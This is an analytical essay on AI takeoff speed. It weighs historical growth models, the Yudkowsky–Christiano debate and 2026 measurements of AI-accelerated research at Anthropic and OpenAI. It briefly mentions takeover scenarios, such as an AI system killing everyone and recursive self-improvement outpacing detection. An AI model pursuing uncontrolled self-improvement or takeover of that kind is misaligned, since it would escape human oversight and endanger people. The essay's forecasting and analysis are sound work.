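A discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives another example, in which AI can fully replace human work and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1% of human output to 100%, which, with a little ordinary growth, had already doubled the total. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the borderline for a four-year doubling to finish before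 the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only a third as much as people, and world output would not have come close to doubling in the four years before.

AI companies' revenues have been growing about threefold a year, but that growth would have to continue until AI produced as much as all human workers. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, raises an earlier estimate from 30% to 40–50%.

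Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to measuring takeoff by output. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on GDP small, perhaps until an AI system kills everyone. In that case growth might stay near 5% a year until the end, and the test would classify the takeoff too late for anyone to use the result. The test can still help in studying the economic loop, which must eventually show up in output. But steady GDP is poor evidence that nothing sudden is happening inside AI companies.

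### The population that was supposed to become infinite

One famous extrapolation of accelerating growth reached its date three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years:

population = 179 billion / (years left until the end of 2026)^0.99

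Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula predicted population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
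| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Von Foerster and his coauthors chose this curve because they supposed that a larger human population would be better at keeping its members alive, since people can communicate and cooperate. On that assumption, the growth rate rises with population, as it rose with the economy's size in the 40-year example. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their growth slows as they get more crowded.

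The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7% over two thousand years. The formula had also seemed to get more reliable over time. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their data. A historian quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) says the formula then worked for another three decades and began to fail around 1993.

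The forecast failed because of an assumption about people's behaviour. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The 1960 paper did discuss smaller families, but it said that stopping the growth would mean cutting family size to just above two children, and that a "peoplo-stat" to do this would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Families have since come close to that size in much of the world without any such device.

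Von Foerster probably didn't expect a catastrophe. He picked 13 November because it was his birthday, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and von Foerster as expecting some limit to intervene. The episode is still a problem for anyone who extrapolates a growth curve today, because two thousand years of data, a plausible mechanism and thirty years of successful prediction weren't enough to show that the mechanism would last.

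### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation for the curve, in a paper on population and technology since one million BC. A population twice as large should produce about twice as many useful ideas, and everyone can benefit from an idea such as the plough once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because families grew until food was scarce again. Together, these effects make the population's percentage growth rate roughly proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's formula.

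Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut Australia, Tasmania and the Americas off from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced by the time Europeans arrived. Kremer found that Eurasia and Africa had the best technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while Tasmania's technology lagged behind Australia's. Regions differ in much besides size, including the crops and animals available to them, so these few cases can't prove the theory, but they support it in a way that fitting another curve to world population could not.

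### One curve or several steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described the world economy as growing at a nearly constant rate for a long time and then switching to a much faster one. If a single feedback loop had been at work all along, growth should have sped up smoothly instead. Hanson preferred a version with three modes.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Starts to dominate |
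|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode of economic growth is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is about as large as the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson estimated that this jump was likely within a century.

Farming took over sharply, and Hanson suggested that this was because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over gradually, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farmers. A new mode that replaces the old one therefore arrives faster than one that works alongside it. Results in the growth models depend heavily on the same distinction between replacing and complementing human labour. Even a gradual switch could be quick by everyday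 standards. Hanson illustrated a future switch by assuming that the new economy would complement the old one as strongly as industry complemented farming. Six years after the first noticeable effect on growth, output in his example had still multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years.

AI Impacts reached a similar view of the past by applying Christiano's test on a longer timescale. It looked for periods in which world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long, and found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It probably also met the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution, the largest economic change in the last five thousand years, counts as slow by this standard because slower doublings led up to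 it.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely mainly on the same series, compiled by the economist Brad De Long. Nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC, so De Long inferred it from rough population estimates and the assumption that income per person hardly changed. For most of the record, the output figures are therefore guesses about population. AI Impacts also warned in a 2020 note on its spreadsheet that the spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

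Hanson's forecast also has weaknesses. It depends on only three ratios between successive modes, and one of them compares human hunters with the growth of animals' brains over 550 million years, which isn't economic growth. His preferred model also implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. The actual figure was nearer 3%. When Hanson fitted the model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the next century, but output actually rose 37-fold. A version with four modes predicted a 35-fold rise, but it put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

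The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since found steps in the population data too. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), he reports that von Foerster's curve fits well only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve. Its growth then became about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels. He predicts that population will peak around 2030. But his formula has to peak in the year when the old curve would have reached infinity, so the date comes from his choice of formula as much as from the data.

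The evidence that growth accelerated in steps matters because steps give less warning than a smooth curve. If growth has been accelerating steadily, people can watch the doubling times shrink. In Hanson's account, the new growth mode starts as a tiny, fast-growing part of the economy, and total growth hardly changes until that part is large.

### Why a good model would still give a poor date

In 2020, David Roodman returned to a single curve, fitting it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to the model, so that a plague or an unusually inventive century affects all later output. His model therefore gives a range of dates when output could become infinite, rather than von Foerster's single day. Extrapolating the basic curve gives 2047, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving.

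Nobody takes a forecast of infinite output in 2047 literally, but Roodman's random shocks show how much of the apparent precision in such forecasts comes from leaving chance out. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds chance to the growth law for automated AI research by letting improvements arrive one at a time at random moments. This makes the date of an explosion in progress uncertain, but whether one happens still depends on whether r is above 1.

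Suppose each improvement doubles the efficiency of AI software, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and the other numbers are those in Chan and colleagues' example. The explosion then comes after 19 months on average, with a standard deviation of 7 months. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so when 19 days remain on average, the standard deviation is 7 days. These figures assume that the observer knows r exactly. If r could be anywhere near 1, extremely long waits become common enough to make the average wait infinite, even among cases where an explosion is certain to happen eventually.

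### The slowdown, and what might reverse it

The most obvious objection to all these curves is that growth stopped accelerating. A commenter on Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* estimates that the world economy was growing at a little under 6% a year in 1955. Output has since doubled about four times. Previously, four doublings always brought a clear rise in the growth rate, but this time the rate has fallen by almost half. The commenter concludes that the growth rate may have peaked permanently.

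Davidson's report describes two trends that suggest different forecasts for economic growth. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. In the richest countries, however, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. The second trend has much better data, and Davidson gives it more weight for the near future. For the longer run, he gives more weight to the first, which covers a hundred times as many years.

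He reconciles them with Kremer's mechanism, which worked until about 1880. After that, people in the richest countries used higher incomes to live better and had fewer children. Rising output no longer increased the number of people having ideas. This broke the feedback loop, and growth settled at a steady rate that depended on how fast the number of researchers rose. Poorer countries made the same change later, which helps explain why world growth didn't peak until the mid-twentieth century.

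Machines could restore the link between output and ideas, because more output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Coefficient Giving therefore treats the past acceleration as a reason to expect a new one, provided AI becomes a good enough substitute for human labour. It calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". It also finds stagnation plausible, because the number of researchers will probably rise more slowly as population growth slows.

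Davidson's argument makes the best use of the long record, because it explains the slowdown as well as the acceleration and shows what would have to change for growth to accelerate again. But it may repeat von Foerster's mistake. Von Foerster assumed that people would keep having children as long as they could feed them, and Davidson similarly assumes that firms will keep buying machines as long as there is output to buy them with. Firms have a stronger reason than parents had, since a profitable machine pays for the next one, but laws or a lack of customers might still stop them.

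The record is also much weaker evidence about how fast growth could become than about whether it can accelerate. A human population can hardly grow by more than about 4% a year, because children take so long to grow up, so no feedback loop that depended on births could have doubled the world economy in a year, however strong it was. Factories can make robots in weeks and a data centre can copy an AI system in minutes, so the slow pace of past transitions isn't good evidence that a future one would be slow.

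### Jumps in single technologies

World output reflects the combined effects of thousands of technologies, so a jump in one of them could easily go unnoticed in the total. In 2020 AI Impacts published a survey that looked for sudden leaps in several dozen technological trends. It measured each leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Ten leaps clearly amounted to more than a century of progress.

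Some of the ten came from building something far bigger than anyone had built before, such as the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Others used a new physical principle or material. The telegraph cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from days to minutes, nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives, and a ceramic discovered in 1987 became a superconductor at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. Each leap was in a single, narrow measure of performance, and such a leap may make little difference to anything else. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship and proved most useful for laying telegraph cable.

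Sudden leaps happen, but we can't estimate from the survey how often, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The results also fit two different expectations about AI. It might be like the bridge, where anyone with enough money could have made the jump earlier, or like fission, where little happens before a threshold is crossed and a great deal happens afterward.

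Christiano expects AI to follow neither pattern. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would already transform the economy. Developers also have a strong incentive to build it, because six months of profits from it would be enormous.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that a design with most of the ideas of a successful one often has almost none of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers didn't first build aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a small technical advance on earlier systems but performed far above the previous trend.

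Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden progress to increased investment. Few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind put a large team on the problem, and progress is easy to speed up in a field that has had little investment. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would be spending so much on it that no newcomer could make such a leap by spending more. This explains Go well, and AI now attracts investment on the scale he had in mind. His argument does less to rule out a leap caused by a new idea that money alone wouldn't have produced.

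### Apes and people as a precedent

Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, and we shared an ancestor with them only a few million years ago. Yet chimpanzees have no technology close to ours, such as spacecraft that can reach the Moon. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest change in an AI system might too.

Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and offspring, not technology, and that for most of that history general intelligence was only a small part of what helped an ape to survive. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly when the pressures shift. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as possible. If general intelligence is so valuable, they should find weak versions of it early and improve them step by step, so an AI equivalent to a chimpanzee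 would already be worth a good deal to its owner.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that evolution wasn't selecting for nuclear engineers either. It selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. So some fairly simple design, trained on a few tasks, works on a vast range of others. This is a fact about what kinds of minds are possible, and it holds whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers could come across such a design just as abruptly.

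*continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that Christiano's reply depends on two claims: that evolution overlooked easy changes that would have made apes much more capable, and that AI developers do not overlook easy changes to their own systems. A commenter points out that if the first claim has a 50% chance of being wrong and the second a 70% chance, the reply has an 85% chance of failing, which is correct if the claims are independent. But even if the reply fails, Yudkowsky's precedent is a single case in which the abrupt part took hundreds of thousands of years. Predicting a jump within days or months from that case requires assuming that AI development would be about a million times faster than evolution. It might be, but the ape precedent is not evidence for that.

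The two also disagreed about what happens as AI begins to improve itself. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear reactor, where raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. He thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might precede one that was great at it by only a month, or an hour. Christiano doubted that AI would already be able to double its own abilities in seconds when it first overtook human researchers. He expected it to overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, and a doubling would then still take something like a year. The next might take six months and the one after that three.

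That reasoning seems sound as long as developers use each system as soon as it helps. In 2021 Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on programming well before anything more dramatic. Coding tools have developed in roughly that order, from little measurable benefit in early 2025 to the large gains that Anthropic's staff reported a year later. He also named the main exception, which is that if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day began to, the accumulated improvement would arrive all at once.

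## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

Several measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest that the gradual speed-up of AI research that Christiano expected has begun. They are hard to interpret because progress can also speed up when a developer buys more chips or researchers find one good new method.

A new method seems to have caused an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers were also using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning. These changes could explain the acceleration even if AI did none of the research. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and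 recent training may have done little to prepare models for those limits.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside an AI developer. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

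METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the gap by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be very surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

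METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People are still part of this feedback loop. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

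Spending on chips may still contribute to the acceleration. A company that runs more AI agents on its research needs more chips to run them, even if the number it uses for training grows no faster than before. The resulting progress comes from the research loop, but it doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between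 capabilities and safety. The published scores are decent evidence that something sped up, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold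 for AI-accelerated progress, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### A steeper trend or a single step

One unusually good model could explain why Anthropic's scores rose faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, with a jump at Claude Mythos and little change in pace otherwise. The unreleased models in METR's data are not, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

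dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that both a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep afterward also matched the data well. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's previous largest, so some of the gain may have come from an increase in size that doesn't happen every year. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

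A steeper trend matters more than a one-time jump because its effect grows every year. But METR's main comparison is between two periods, each with its own rate of progress, so it can detect only one change of pace. In a self-reinforcing process, the pace would have to keep increasing. Anthropic's index has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, up from an implied rate of roughly 15. If it kept rising by 29 points a year for the next decade, AI would improve very quickly but without accelerating further.

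### How much of the research AI does

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on the assessment, estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). She treats progress as the product of training compute and better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

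Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and the number of experiments stays the same, making research three times as productive takes nine times as much labour. Cotra used a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed may now be about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

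The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for two-thirds of research instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 3 to 5. The staff's estimates are also unreliable. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the results of an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of problems with the sample size, the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a METR study that measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which was probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

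Records of actual work don't rely on people's estimates of their own speed, which can be wrong. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this probably meant individual researchers were more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed. One objection was that writing more code might let a team test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

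The eightfold rise in code means either that extra code can partly replace other research work, or that much of the extra code isn't worth much. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of everyone's time, the other work would become a bottleneck. Even if coding became instant, people could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

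Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses, not how much faster that labour makes its research. Buying more computing power would raise the figure even if the agents achieved nothing. OpenAI noted that more computing power had affected its results and that people still had to steer the work.

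### Research judgement

AI could do most of the coding while people might still have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, shared by all the models, did the programming. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and *TasteVal* compared the models with only the best human attempt.

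The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher who reaches the expert's result with half as much experimental compute scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the human experts' cost per run. Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

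The acceleration disappears when Sherburn measures the models by their final scores. Performance then doubles every 14.6 months, with no change in the trend. The two results are compatible because each further improvement on a problem usually takes more computing power than the last, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have matched the expert's result with far less computing power. The multiplier matters more for the research loop, since experiments are a likely bottleneck, but it is imprecise because it is based on eight problems.

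TasteVal also gives the model the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one, which is a large part of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Human researchers match the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. Because the test treats human opinion as correct, a model would also lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers when its judgement was better than theirs. Even so, the evidence that AI can run a research project well is much stronger than the evidence that it can choose one well.

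Neither test measures feedback. They measure abilities that would strengthen the research loop, whatever produced those abilities.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. This loss is the logarithm of "perplexity", which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step.

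In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The acceleration is surprising because equal reductions in loss normally take larger and larger increases in computing power.

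Much of the contrast comes from how little changed beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through later stages of training. If the faster trend lasted until November, the total fall since late 2022 would be about 0.19, or roughly 0.05 a year, which is a little over twice the earlier pace rather than seven times.

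One plausible explanation for the break, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. Once pretraining worked at larger scale, OpenAI could have applied those two years of ideas and trained larger models with computing power it already had. Catching up in this way would need no help from AI systems doing research. Such systems may still have helped, but a sharp break in one company's loss isn't enough to distinguish catching up from acceleration by AI.

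The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The test sample is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Even if the figures are right, loss doesn't measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's, makes the same point.

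A gain in pretraining may also not appear in capability scores. On 5 December METR discussed why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend when two capability indices, Epoch AI's and METR's own, don't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily gain as much from thinking for longer. The sevenfold change therefore shouldn't be read as a sevenfold change in how fast AI is becoming more capable.

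### Solved mathematics problems and ARC-AGI-3

Two of the most abrupt gains of 2026 were in mathematics and on a reasoning test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Li and colleagues report that in September OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can become singular in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

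The other case is ARC-AGI-3, which puts the test-taker in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version.

Steady improvement can produce a jump like this. If the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, roughly double every month, the success rate rises from 1% to 79% in eight months.

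| Months since March 2026 | Score if the odds grow at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| −8 | 0.003% |
| −4 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 12 | 99% |

The scores stay near zero for a long time, rise suddenly and then level off, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout. The jump in the score is therefore not evidence that the models started improving faster. Their ability may still not have grown steadily, since they scored *below* 1% in March and may have had further to go.

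Benchmark scores also depend on the test setup. In ARC Prize's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. That gain matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but it didn't come from the model becoming more intelligent.

Something similar probably happened in mathematics. People had already solved most of the easier problems, so the famous open problems are the ones that were too hard for them. An AI system that improves steadily will therefore solve almost none of them until it approaches the level of the best mathematicians, and may then solve many within months.

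There was also a backlog, because nobody had tried a system this good on the whole list. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Li and colleagues describe as 372 groups of related results, and soon withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A burst of results was likely whenever a company first paid for such a search. The pace will eventually fall as the accessible problems run out, unless the models keep improving.

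The results are strong evidence of how capable AI has become at mathematics. In djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so the models weren't just good at one easy kind of proof. But the results are much weaker evidence of how fast AI's underlying ability was rising when they appeared.

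Tests that are too easy cause the opposite problem. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test suite, so METR could hardly measure its capability, and the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might have been a statistical artefact. Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. The title of a 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

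### Naam's case against an explosion

In September, Ramez Naam (2026) disputed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an explosion was under way. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

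The claim that there were no signs of acceleration looks weaker after METR's assessment, published six weeks later. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which wouldn't have happened if AI had only been keeping progress from slowing. Like Naam, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

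The new data allow a rough check of Naam's separate claim about the strength of the loop. If the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, a 1% improvement from an outside source, such as more chips, leads to another 0.2%, then 0.04% and so on, for a total of 1.25%. With a tenth, the total is 1.11%. A loop as weak as Naam thinks would therefore make progress 11% to 25% faster.

If Anthropic's progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for four-fifths of that increase, AI has added about 72% to the speed of progress. The loop would then have about 0.4 of the strength it needs, two to four times Naam's figure. METR estimates that progress is 1.4 times as fast across all developers. If AI accounts for the same share of that increase, the loop would have about 0.24 of the strength it needs, close to the top of Naam's range.

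This calculation assumes that the loop has settled at a steady pace. Some of the speed-up may come from researchers using AI tools heavily for the first time, which can happen only once, so the loop's true strength could be lower. Its strength could also rise as AI takes over more of the work. But on all these figures, the loop is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Naam seems to have been wrong that progress was not accelerating, but may still be right that there is no explosion.

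Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with faster researchers building AI that made them faster still. A simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year, but it requires this loop to become much stronger than the calculation above suggests it is now. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The disagreement is largely about a number that no outsider can yet measure well, and Naam has called for better data.

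### How much data it would take to tell

An explosion might not be visible in its early stages, even with perfect data. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could recognise one, using the same randomly timed improvements as in their model of the explosion's date. Either the improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or each one makes the next arrive sooner, which leads to infinite capability at a finite date. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and must choose between the two possibilities with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

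Suppose each improvement doubles the efficiency of AI software and the first takes 4.5 months on average. If progress is accelerating as in Chan and colleagues' example, where r is about 1.39, the second takes 3.4 months on average. But these times vary randomly, so a single doubling in 3.4 months would be unremarkable whether or not progress was accelerating. Evidence of acceleration builds up only as later doublings become much faster than the first.

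For weak acceleration, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. The exponent arises because later improvements are much more informative than earlier ones, so the total evidence grows with roughly the cube of their number. If ℓ is half as large, the observer needs about 59% more improvements.

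The size of each improvement makes a large difference. All three rows below use the same example, and the first two come from the approximate formula.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Share of the expected time still left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | about 60% |
| 10% | about 30 | about a third |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 9% |

If progress comes in doublings, the explosion takes 19 months on average. The observer can be reasonably sure of it only after about 17 months, when software is 512 times as efficient as it was at the start and about seven weeks remain. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can tell while most of the time remains.

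Weaker acceleration is harder to detect. If r is 1.2 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, the formula gives about 19 doublings. These would take around four years and make software half a million times as efficient. During that time, steady exponential growth would remain a reasonable explanation of the data.

Real observers have much less information. OpenAI's loss record contains 13 models, only some of them from after the break. Each model combines many improvements of unknown size, and nobody outside the company sees when they were made. If the observer doesn't know the initial rate, Li and colleagues think the test may need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. If the observer also doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak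 to detect with that many.

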